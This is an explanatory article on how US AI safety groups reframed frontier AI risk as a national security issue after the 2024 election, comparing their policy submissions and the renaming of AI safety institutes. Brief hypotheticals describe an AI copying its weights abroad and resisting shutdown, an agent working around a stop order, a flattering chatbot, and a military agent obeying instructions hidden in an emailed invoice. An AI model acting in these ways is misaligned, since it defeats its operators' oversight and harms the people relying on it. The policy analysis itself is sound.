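# How US AI safety advocates recast frontier AI risk as a national security problem

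## What does it mean to treat AI risk as a national security problem?

Since the November 2024 presidential election, many American researchers and advocacy groups who worry about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence have presented those risks as threats to national security. Before then, they mostly described AI as a danger to humanity and asked for regulation to contain it. They now speak more often of biological weapons, Chinese theft of American AI, and AI systems that escape their operators and threaten the state. Supporters of the change say it preserved the advocates' influence under an administration that had little patience for their earlier language. Critics say it encourages a race with China and neglects harms that are not security threats.

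### Frontier AI and what people fear from it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models count changes every few months. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It sorts the risks into malicious use (such as cyberattacks or help with a biological weapon), malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks (such as effects on labour markets and human autonomy). A security agency will see a cyberattack or a runaway system as its responsibility much more readily than job losses.

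Definitions of loss of control differ in ways that matter to a government. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that the European wording leaves room for recovery. They also quote the definition in a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions and so would cover a good deal of ordinary faulty software. The most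 useful definition is probably one in between, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Such a failure could be a national emergency even if engineers ended it after a week.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers loss of control both through people passively ceding it and through AI systems actively undermining it in pursuit of their own goals. It describes evidence that today's systems have used limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios. This evidence bears on components of the problem but does not show that a current system could cause a full loss of control.

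Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It is one possible cause of loss of control, and people often confuse the two. A chatbot that flatters users who want accurate answers is misaligned, but anyone can still switch it off. Stix and colleagues argue that a malfunction could cause loss of control even if researchers had solved alignment.

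Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to cut precautions because each fears that the other will get ahead. Bengio and colleagues describe a trade-off that competing companies face between releasing products faster and investing in risk reduction. Race dynamics between states resemble what scholars call the security dilemma. When one state acts to protect itself, others cannot tell whether it means to defend or to attack, so they take protective measures of their own, and everyone ends up less secure (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025).

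### The advocates and their agenda in 2023 and 2024

Technical groups such as Apollo Research and METR test AI models and study how control over them might fail. Think tanks such as RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology write for officials. Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute, the AI Policy Institute and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund lobby, commission polls or organise open letters. The categories overlap, and the groups disagree about many things, including whether anyone should build much more powerful systems.

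A few donors supply much of the money, so several organisations behind a proposal may share a donor. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It made the founding grant to the Georgetown centre and has also supported AI work at RAND and the Center for AI Safety. The Future of Life Institute's largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. RAND also gets most of its funding from government contracts, which gives it a standing with defence officials that a campaign group lacks.

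The early demands of AI safety advocates were broad. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

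In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group, drafted a bill requiring developers to get a federal permit for the most powerful models. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund backed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Other groups asked for mandatory testing before release, outside audits, and money for the AI Safety Institute, a testing body the Biden administration had set up in the Commerce Department.

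Security arguments were already part of US AI policy. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later, its executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers report on their largest models. The dangers listed in the order included help with biological weapons and the evasion of human control. In early 2024, the consultancy Gladstone AI delivered an action plan commissioned by the State Department. Stix and colleagues quote its definition of loss of control, in which a future system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

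People were also arguing over such language before the election. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was a matter of national security and that the United States must win the race to build it. A month later Deogin (2024) replied in *Against Aschenbrenner* that this narrative made the dangerous world it described more likely. After the election, then, many groups changed their emphasis, making national security their main argument instead of one among several.

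### The change of government

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order the same day. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. This began an approach one can call dominance politics, which makes American leadership over rivals the first aim of AI policy.

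The word "safety" quickly became a liability. In February Vice President J.D. Vance told an international summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." According to Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*, the administration was preparing to gut the AI Safety Institute through firings, and Britain had just dropped "Safety" from the name of its own institute. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also released a model that was reportedly remarkably efficient, which drew politicians' attention to competition with China.

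Some people in the field had expected this. Soon after the election, they advised colleagues to look for proposals that served both American security interests and AI safety. One example was closer monitoring of the chip supply chain, which would hinder smuggling to China and also build the government's capacity to oversee AI. When the White House invited comments on its action plan, many groups took this approach in their March 2025 submissions.

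### How an issue becomes a security issue

The standard account of such moves is securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). It starts from the observation that the size of a danger does not determine whether a state treats it as a security issue. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of road accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do. Governments accept road accidents as a fact of life but have suspended civil rights and gone to war to fight terrorism.

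On this account, securitization begins when a speaker, usually someone in authority such as a minister, declares that something's survival is under threat. The theorists call the threatened thing the referent object. It is often the state, though it can be a national identity, an industry or the planet's climate. The speaker then claims that ordinary procedures are too slow or too weak, and asks for an exceptional measure. An audience, which may be the public or a small circle of political and military leaders, has to accept the claim. If the audience refuses, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move", and the issue stays in ordinary politics, where people bargain over it.

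Securitization theory does not address whether a given danger is real. E-IR's textbook chapter *Securitisation Theory* illustrates this with the Islamic State group. No securitization scholar denies that the group carried out attacks; the scholars study how leaders used those attacks to justify war and emergency powers. Wæver preferred to return issues to normal politics where possible. Other scholars object that some dangers, including climate change, deserve the mobilization that only treating them as security issues can bring. Saying that advocates have "securitized" AI is therefore a description, though the term often implies some suspicion.

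Securitization theory fits the American advocates imperfectly, because it gives the main role to people who can order exceptional measures, and a nonprofit cannot. E-IR classes think tanks and academics as "functional actors", who influence how a threat is described but lack the power to move it beyond normal politics. But a group that itself names the threat and asks for action does more than that. It makes a securitizing move, addressed to officials in the hope that they will later repeat it with their own authority.

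The exceptional measure is often missing as well. Testing requirements and tighter rules on chip sales pass through ordinary law, whatever language their supporters use. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes threat-based language, which points to concrete adversaries and legitimises extraordinary measures, from risk-based language, which leads to prevention within ordinary regulation. It concludes that the risk-based approach allows more sustainable and cooperative responses. Much American advocacy mixes the two. Even when AI is accepted as a security threat, that does not determine what institutions do next. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that securitisation theory explains well why AI reached the security agenda but is much weaker on how institutions then act on the threat.

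### One risk, stated twice

Suppose an AI system at an American company copies its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to rented servers abroad. It keeps running there, earns money to pay for more computers, and resists every attempt to shut it down.

An advocate can present losing control of an AI system as a danger to humanity or as a danger to the United States. In the first framing, any developer in any country could lose control of such a system and people everywhere would bear the consequences, so the governments that host the leading developers must agree on limits that bind all of them. In the second, the system is a hostile actor, belonging to no state, inside the networks that run American power stations and banks. The US government therefore needs to know which systems could do this, keep them contained, and find out whether a rival is about to release one.

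| Element | Humanity is the thing to protect | The United States is the thing to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Scientists, public figures | Defence analysts, former officials |
| Threat | An uncontrolled system, whoever built it | An uncontrolled system that can reach American infrastructure, or a rival's reckless project |
| Audience | All governments with frontier developers, and their publics | The President, Congress, defence and intelligence agencies |
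| Natural measures | Shared limits on training, a pause, international inspection, open exchange of safety research | Government testing, guarded data centres, emergency plans, intelligence on foreign laboratories, export controls |

Testing AI systems and better protecting their weights from theft make sense whether AI is framed as a risk to humanity or to national security. The two framings can lead to different conclusions about other measures. If the goal is to protect humanity, American engineers should probably give Chinese engineers any technique that keeps an AI system under control, since a failure in Shanghai would hurt people in Ohio. A security official will ask whether the technique also makes Chinese systems more useful to the Chinese army. Similarly, a pause in AI development is an obvious response to a technology that nobody can control, but a government focused on a rival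 will tend to see it as falling behind. The national security framing doesn't rule out a pause, because a state can decide that its own companies' systems are the nearest danger to it, but the officials who usually work with that framing are less used to thinking that way.

Both versions can appear in the same document. Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. The mildest class, "deviation", extends up to the level of economic damage that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to mark a national-level event. Above it is "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain, though perhaps with great difficulty. The most severe class, "strict" loss of control, is human extinction.

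Security scholars call the humanity version macrosecuritization. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposed a framework for security policy centred on the survival of humankind. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, observes that Sears adopted the Copenhagen theorists' scheme of threats and exceptional measures but presented security in a largely positive light, whereas the theory's founders had been wary of it. Deogin used Sears's later work to criticise Aschenbrenner, and counted words to show which version he had chosen. *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. A word count is a crude measure, and a writer may think that protecting America is the best way to protect everyone else, but the count does show whom the text addresses.

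### Three things that "reframing" can mean

People who say that advocates reframed AI risk may mean any of three changes, and each needs its own evidence.

An AI safety group can adopt the language of national security in different ways. It may relabel an old demand. A group that asked in 2023 for tests of dangerous capabilities before release, and in 2025 asks for "national security evaluations" of the same models, wants the same companies to do the same thing. A group may also reorder its demands. Controls on chip sales might move from the middle of a submission to its first page, while legal liability for developers moves towards the back. Or a group may add a new demand, such as asking intelligence agencies to watch Chinese AI laboratories for signs of an accident.

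A single statement can involve more than one of these. In February 2025 Varun Krovi, executive director of the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, told Tech Brew that chip export controls and federal support for domestic chip production would improve AI safety and security in line with the administration's commitment to innovation. The appeal to innovation is relabelling. Leading with chips looks like reordering, since his organisation had spent the previous summer campaigning for Senate Bill 1047, but a short comment to a reporter is weak evidence of what a group has stopped asking for. In the same article, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute spoke of both "strategic advantage over China" and "preventing catastrophic risks", adding the new argument while keeping the old one.

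The difference matters for the two main objections. Relabelling doesn't change the policy, so a critic has to show that the words themselves do harm, for instance by hardening attitudes towards China. Reordering priorities can push a harm off the agenda without anyone deciding to abandon it, and advocates seldom announce that they have stopped pressing for something. A new demand has to be defended on its merits, regardless of the language that led to it. To tell the three apart, one has to compare, item by item, what each group asked for before and after the election.

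## What did advocacy groups change in what they asked for?

The people in the AI safety field who advised colleagues to seek common ground with the new administration also ranked projects by their chances of success, with chip policy first. They thought the administration might accept registries of advanced chips, rewards for reporting smuggling, and a requirement that distributors check who their customers are. They also expected it to give fair consideration to limits on AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction and to better cybersecurity at American laboratories. Hardware that proves where a chip is located seemed possible to them, but it would cost more and fit poorly with the party's preference for less regulation.

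The same advisers had little hope for international treaties on AI safety. A treaty that slowed development would hurt American companies most, and Trump had shown little interest in agreements without an immediate benefit to the United States. They therefore considered a global pause, a multinational consortium to build advanced AI, and the various United Nations proposals unlikely to succeed. They saw nearly as little promise in domestic rules that put limits or duties on companies. The advisers suggested giving American security and economic interests moderate weight in new proposals, and at least not campaigning for anything that clearly conflicted with those interests.

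Groups may not have followed this advice. The consultation on the AI Action Plan is better evidence of what they asked for, because many of them answered the same question within a few days of each other. The question, printed in the Federal Register (2025) on 6 February, was hardly neutral. The White House asked which policies would sustain and enhance America's "AI dominance" and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. Comments were due by 15 March, and the government later published more than 10,000 of them, according to Mondaq's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*.

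A question like that encourages similar answers. The law and policy journal Just Security compared submissions from companies, trade associations and think tanks, and found concern about China's progress in nearly all of them. OpenAI even called the right to train on copyrighted material a matter of national security. Because mentions of China or American leadership were so common in March 2025, safety groups' recommendations are a better guide to what had changed than their opening paragraphs.

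### The Future of Life Institute before and after the election

The Future of Life Institute's demands are the easiest to compare, because it published long lists of them both before and after the election. *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) responded to a roadmap for AI legislation that four senators had issued a month earlier. It mainly proposed a licensing system. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems would have to prove them safe, secure and beneficial before release, independent auditors could block a release, and a new federal authority would oversee the whole field. A system would need a licence if it passed any of several thresholds, such as 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training or 100 billion parameters.

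The institute also wanted strict liability for the most powerful systems, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. American law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities. A victim could recover the full damages from any company in the supply chain, and the companies would then have to divide the cost among themselves.

The list also covered autonomous weapons, the separation of nuclear launch systems from the Pentagon's new AI-assisted command network, liability for deepfakes, and labels on AI-generated content. In the introduction, the institute warned of systematic discrimination against disadvantaged communities. It also devoted whole sections to national security and export controls, where it proposed testing powerful models for biological and chemical dangers in a secure facility and training advanced AI only on chips that can report their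 location and shut down in an emergency. The institute was therefore already making security arguments five months before Trump won.

Jason Van Beek, its chief government affairs officer, wrote its response to the White House. He had spent 20 years working for John Thune, by then the Republican leader in the Senate. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) began with the need to protect the presidency from losing power to an out-of-control AI or a rival authority. In securitization theory, this narrowed the referent object, the thing to be protected, to a single office. The argument is true but limited, since a system that nobody can stop would take power from everyone, including the president. Van Beek was fairly obviously writing for the president.

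The demand under that heading was more drastic than anything in the 2024 paper. Van Beek asked for a moratorium on developing future systems with the potential to escape human control, including systems that can improve or copy themselves, to allow time for safeguards. In 2024 the institute wanted auditors to be able to stop the release of a dangerous system, but it did not ask for a halt to building a whole class of them. The idea of a moratorium goes back to the institute's 2023 open letter. In this case, national security language did not come with milder demands, and the moratorium also went against the post-election advice not to restrict American companies.

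Van Beek also asked for mandatory off-switches that would automatically halt an AI system if it behaved dangerously. Only a person could turn the system back on. The most capable systems would have a dead-man's switch, which shuts a machine down unless someone keeps signalling that it may run. He wanted to require large clusters of advanced chips to renew a licence regularly by exchanging signals with authorised servers. The chips would stop working if the check failed or if they left an approved area.

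On exports, he coined the name "RESTRICT models" for the small group of systems too dangerous to share with adversaries. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, would decide which models belonged in the group, based on their use in cyberattacks and biological weapons and on intelligence agencies' assessments. The limits would also apply to models published openly. Most of this is a new label for what the institute had already supported. In 2024 the institute backed a bill to let the Commerce Department control exports of AI systems, and asked Congress to amend the bill so that open publication counted as an export.

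Van Beek did leave out an earlier warning and a proposal on China, though. The 2024 paper had warned that broad chip controls do not distinguish chips for video games from chips for training military AI, and that they might be pushing China towards technological self-reliance. The institute had also suggested relaxing controls for demonstrably low-risk customers, with location-reporting chips as a safeguard. Van Beek still preferred targeted restrictions to blanket ones.

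Other proposals had little to do with security in the usual sense:

- The Labor Department would track how many jobs AI replaces, state by state.
- Congress and the Federal Trade Commission would act against AI capable of superhuman persuasion, ending in a ban.
- The White House Faith Office would help lead a council of religious representatives to advise on AI ethics.
- Antitrust agencies would prevent a few technology companies from controlling AI, which Van Beek presented partly as a way to prevent loss of control.

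He also wanted AI companies to show that they could resist foreign theft before they got privileged access to the electricity grid. His reasoning for this is rather muddled, since much of it concerns attacks on AI systems that help run the grid, a different problem from spies copying a model.

Licences, independent audits, strict liability, a central regulator, autonomous weapons, deepfakes, content labels and discrimination all disappeared. This may be partly because the 2024 paper followed headings that senators had chosen and asked Congress for laws, whereas the Action Plan was a programme for the executive branch, which cannot rewrite liability law by itself. But Van Beek did ask the administration to work with Congress on penalties for persuasive AI and on a whistleblower programme, so he could have raised liability in the same way.

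A month later, the institute's policy director gave a talk to AI safety researchers, *The White House AI Action Plan* (Brakel, 2025), in which he listed what he thought a serious plan would contain. The list included the moratorium on self-improving and self-replicating systems, a shutdown mechanism for all models, chip governance, incident reporting, and measures on manipulation and jobs. Brakel did not mention the presidency or the Faith Office, but he added mandatory testing for weapons risks and a single government body responsible for oversight, neither of which Van Beek had requested. The talk was very short and he called the list his personal view, so it is limited evidence. It does suggest that the institute included the most unusual parts of the submission to appeal to the administration, and that it would have made the core demands to anybody.

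### From safety duties to chip controls

The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund moved further. In the summer of 2024 it was still campaigning for the safety duties in Senate Bill 1047. By March 2025 it was using the headings nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness, borrowed from the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. The center's founder Dan Hendrycks had just published the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI.

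The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* uses "nonproliferation" to mean keeping advanced chips away from rogue actors. The fund wanted stronger export controls, a licensing and notification system for controlled chips, and mandatory technology to verify their location. For deterrence, it recommended more spying on foreign frontier AI projects, as well as offensive cyber capabilities to discourage rivals from pursuing the riskiest projects. For competitiveness, it recommended domestic chip production, easier immigration for AI researchers, and secure supplies of drones and robots.

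Only one measure in that summary, stronger reporting requirements, puts a duty on American AI developers. The fund asked for it so that the government could see what new models can do, and listed it under deterrence. Most of the burden now falls on chip sellers and foreign governments, where a year earlier it would have fallen on companies such as OpenAI and Google. Asking for offensive cyber operations is also new for a safety group, and continuity in the group's concerns does not justify it.

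The fund also suggested that the government might turn the AI Safety Institute towards enforcing export controls, which was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security. If the whole staff had moved to that work, they would have looked for smuggled chips instead of dangerous capabilities in American models. A charitable reading is that the Institute was in danger of losing its people anyway, and that export enforcement would have kept some technical experts in government, but the fund's summary did not give this reason.

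Other groups tried to save the AI Safety Institute's existing work, with or without its name. *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed an "AI Center of Excellence" within NIST, which would evaluate models with their developers, write standards and deal with AI institutes abroad. The government could create it by restructuring, rehousing or replacing the AI Safety Institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, kept the name and asked the administration to "empower" the AI Safety Institute to protect national security. Its new jobs would include testing Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 and telling the White House how large the American lead was.

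### Tests, audits and contracts

Some requests for testing on national security grounds still covered more than cyberattacks and weapons. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted NIST to also develop standards for measuring whether models deceive people, scheme, recognise their own situation, collude with other AI systems, or automate AI research. Researchers who study loss of control worry about these abilities. The think tank listed them as additional capabilities relevant to national security, and asked for ways to examine them before anyone needed the results.

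Its submission also draws heavily on its earlier work. The footnotes cite its own 2024 reports on verifying chip locations, the export of consumer graphics chips, and an early-warning system for dangerous capabilities. For an organisation like this, the election seems to have changed the framing of its proposals more than their substance. It asked for trust in American AI through "security and reliability", and it promised repeatedly that better testing would help the government avoid unnecessary regulation.

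The Center for AI Policy changed its main demand. Its 2024 bill called for federal permits, which the government could refuse to grant. Its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) instead made "third-party national security audits" the first priority. According to the group's summary, the audits would help security agencies understand the threats and verify that leading American systems were secure. An agency that found a serious problem could presumably act on it, but that power was no longer the group's main demand.

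Although the group adopted the vocabulary of national security, it was blunter about loss of control than anyone else discussed here. It told the White House that a total loss of control over AI could quickly kill millions of people, and it quoted a former OpenAI researcher who said something like a robot rebellion was possible. Just Security reports that the group also wanted realistic simulations of AI-driven attacks, in which AI developers would be required to take part.

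Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed imposing requirements through federal contracts, which an administration can do quickly and without Congress. Any laboratory that builds state-of-the-art models and receives federal contracts would have to show that its systems had strong safeguards against helping anyone make weapons of mass destruction. The group also wanted to use contracts to get cloud companies to check their customers' identities and AI laboratories to accept simulated break-ins by intelligence agencies. A company with no interest in government business can ignore such requirements, whereas a licensing law would apply to every developer above the threshold.

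People who had always worked in national security made similar recommendations. *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank that takes no institutional positions, recommended tighter chip controls, better protection of AI laboratories against theft, research on the reliability of advanced models, screening of orders for synthetic genes, and more government expertise on frontier AI. Nearly all of these proposals also appear in at least one of the safety groups' submissions. This is probably partly because the safety groups had moved towards the defence analysts, and partly because the two had already agreed on more than their different vocabularies suggested.

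The defence analysts also recommended regular talks with China on AI security through an existing working group. The safety groups did not include talks with Beijing among their main recommendations. This is odd, because cooperation with rivals was one of the more natural conclusions of their older argument that AI endangered all humanity. Perhaps analysts with a secure reputation in Washington could risk suggesting it and newcomers felt they could not, but the submissions don't show whether that was the reason.

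### Harms outside national security

The executive order behind the consultation listed human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as the aims of American AI dominance. Americans for Responsible Innovation grouped its 26 recommendations under these headings, with only nine under national security. The recommendations under human flourishing included a Justice Department unit to prosecute AI-assisted scams against older people, laws against deepfake pornography, and stronger privacy protection. Those under competitiveness included job training and protection for whistleblowers who report dangerous practices at AI companies.

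This complicates the charge that advocates had to present every concern as a security threat. The order contained more than one phrase they could use, and Van Beek also used "human flourishing" for his proposals on persuasion and religion. His institute added a concern about jobs that was not among its 2024 recommendations. But neither group made discrimination a priority in March 2025, and the administration's demand for AI free of "engineered social agendas" can't have encouraged them to.

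The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights and civil liberties group, still addressed discrimination in its *CDT Comments on AI Action Plan* (2025). It built its case on executive orders from Trump's first term that told agencies to protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties when they used AI, and argued that the new plan should start from the same principles. It asked NIST to develop standards for current harms, such as privacy violations and systems that don't work, as well as for weapons risks. It defended bias testing partly as a matter of efficiency, since a biased system can waste police time by sending officers after the wrong suspect.

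The Center for Democracy & Technology also adapted its language to its audience, appealing to Republican authority where others pointed to a foreign threat, and kept its agenda largely intact. It was still willing to annoy its reader, criticising the Department of Government Efficiency, then closely linked to Elon Musk, for apparently using AI without transparency or other safeguards. It also disagreed with the Future of Life Institute about open models. Just Security quotes the center's claim that restricting them would not improve public safety or national security, while Van Beek wanted no open-source exception to his proposed export limits.

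### Kept, renamed, added and dropped

In the table, the Future of Life Institute's row compares two full lists of demands. The other rows are more tentative because they use each group's known positions from before the election, such as the permit bill and the campaign for Senate Bill 1047. "Dropped" means a demand is missing from the group's main recommendations in March 2025.

| Group | Kept | Renamed | Added | Dropped |
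|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Whistleblower protection; export limits on dangerous models; chips that can report their location and shut down | Dangerous models became "RESTRICT models"; uncontrolled AI became a threat to the presidency | Moratorium (revived from 2023); off-switches in all advanced systems; persuasion ban; job tracking; role for the Faith Office | Licensing and audits; strict liability; central regulator; autonomous weapons; deepfakes; discrimination; warning about broad controls on China |
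| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Some duty on frontier developers, now in the form of reporting | Government oversight of developers became part of "deterrence" | Offensive cyber capabilities; spying on foreign AI projects; possible export role for the AI Safety Institute | Mandatory safety plans and shutdown ability |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Chip location checks; early warning of dangerous capabilities | AI Safety Institute became an "AI Center of Excellence" | Nothing clear | Nothing clear |
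| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Support for AI work at NIST | Model testing became a national security service | Tests of DeepSeek's R1 | Nothing clear |
| Center for AI Policy | Outside scrutiny of the most powerful models | Scrutiny became "national security audits" | More export control agents; defence against drones | Federal permits |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | Privacy; civil rights; NIST standards | Its principles became Trump's own first-term policy | Criticism of the Department of Government Efficiency | Nothing clear |

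Three groups that had wanted the government to license developers, or to impose safety duties on them by law, left those demands out, as the "dropped" column shows. Groups that had mainly wanted testing, expertise and chip controls had much less to give up. Groups often relabelled their demands, but this conceded little. They made larger changes where an earlier demand would have let the government stop an American company from releasing its product.

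### Why motives are harder to establish

Advocates with different motives could have written the same submission. Some may have reworded their real concerns for a hostile audience, and others may have changed their minds. DeepSeek had released R1 only two months before the deadline, which might have convinced anyone that Chinese competition mattered more than it had seemed to in 2024.

New technical evidence had also arrived. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy cited OpenAI's own report that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and a similar warning from Anthropic about its next model. If a group gave more space to biological weapons after reading those reports, it may have done so because of them, and might have done the same under a different president.

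The Future of Life Institute chose Van Beek, a former Republican Senate aide, to write to a Republican White House, which looks strategic. He may still sincerely believe that the presidency needs protecting from AI, and he had advised on national security and nuclear weapons long before he joined the institute.

A group that left a demand out of a federal submission had not necessarily given it up. Van Beek did not mention state AI laws, but five weeks later Brakel criticised AI companies for trying to get Washington to override them, giving California's Senate Bill 1047 as his example.

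## Why did "safety" give way to "security" and "reliability"?

Engineers distinguished safety, security and reliability long before the distinction mattered in AI policy. Safety concerns harm from faults, such as a badly designed valve, while security concerns harm from adversaries, such as a saboteur who closes the valve. Reliability concerns whether a system does what it should for a given time under given conditions. English is one of the few languages that distinguish safety from security, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both.

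### An AI agent on a military network

Suppose an air force uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to defend a base's computer network. The agent reads reports of suspicious traffic, installs software updates and disconnects infected machines.

An AI agent that handles updates at a military base might work well in tests, then start skipping updates because the base's satellite link is slow. It is unreliable, even though nobody has attacked it and nobody is hurt. Or the agent could work perfectly for a year, until an enemy emails the base an invoice with instructions hidden in the text, and the agent follows them and lets the enemy in. That agent was insecure from the start, even though it was reliable under every condition anyone had tested.

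An agent can also be reliable and secure but unsafe. For example, it might disconnect an infected machine within seconds, as its designers intended, even though that machine runs the patient alarms in the base hospital. Conversely, an agent that stops and calls a technician whenever it is unsure will rarely hurt anyone but will be nearly useless against a fast attack.

The three often overlap. If the hidden instructions make the agent disconnect the hospital, the base has a security breach, a safety accident and a reliability failure at once. A fix that stops the agent from obeying instructions in invoices would help with all three.

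Loss of control is harder to classify. By the engineers' definition, an agent that works around an order to stop is a safety problem, because there is no attacker behind it. But to the people defending the network, it looks like an intruder with a valid password. Advocates could therefore accurately describe the same research as safety, security or reliability work, and in 2025 many of them chose "security" and "reliability".

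The engineering distinction explains only part of what happened to the word "safety". In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit investor that works for American intelligence agencies, sorts AI incidents into intentional ones, such as backdoors and poisoned training data, and unintentional ones, which include unauthorized decisions and discrimination. Engineers would treat bias as a fault like any other, so governments made a political choice when they dropped it from their testing and kept other faults.

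### Two institutes change their names

Britain made the change first. On 14 February 2025, days after Vance's speech in Paris, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would assess frontier AI with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

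Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, leaving out bias changed little of the institute's actual testing. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, he also made a point missing from the announcement, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and said Britain must not ignore this. So the British institute could still study faults that involve no attacker. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office and describes its mission broadly, as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI.

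The American change went further. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would remain within NIST, make voluntary agreements with AI developers, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. The tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

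Several of CAISI's duties concerned foreign countries. It would compare American and adversary AI systems, track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. It would also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

Advocates who adopted the phrase "national security" still had to convince Lutnick that they were not using it to bring in regulation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", although the old institute had no power to regulate anyone. In the same statement, he promised that American AI would stay secure by "our national security standards".

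The mandate's list of duties omits loss of control, deception and bias. The words "such as" allow for other dangers, but "demonstrable" limits which ones qualify. In mid-2025 testers could measure how well a model helped with a cyberattack, whereas the evidence on loss of control came mostly from artificial experiments. The mandate does mention "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. An American model that deceived its own users could be covered only under the general heading of national security risks.

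CAISI has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, so it does not refer only to systems far beyond human ability. The duties listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", which suggests that a new name is weak evidence of new work.

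### The argument that testing speeds adoption

Unlike "security", "reliability" came with a reason for an administration devoted to dominance to pay for testing. The argument is that a country gains little from an excellent AI model if its armed forces and companies don't use it. A general won't let an AI system plan supply convoys, and a bank won't let one approve payments, without good reason to expect it to work. The seller's assurance isn't enough, since the seller wants the sale. Independent tests can provide that reason, so more testing leads to more use, which adds to American power.

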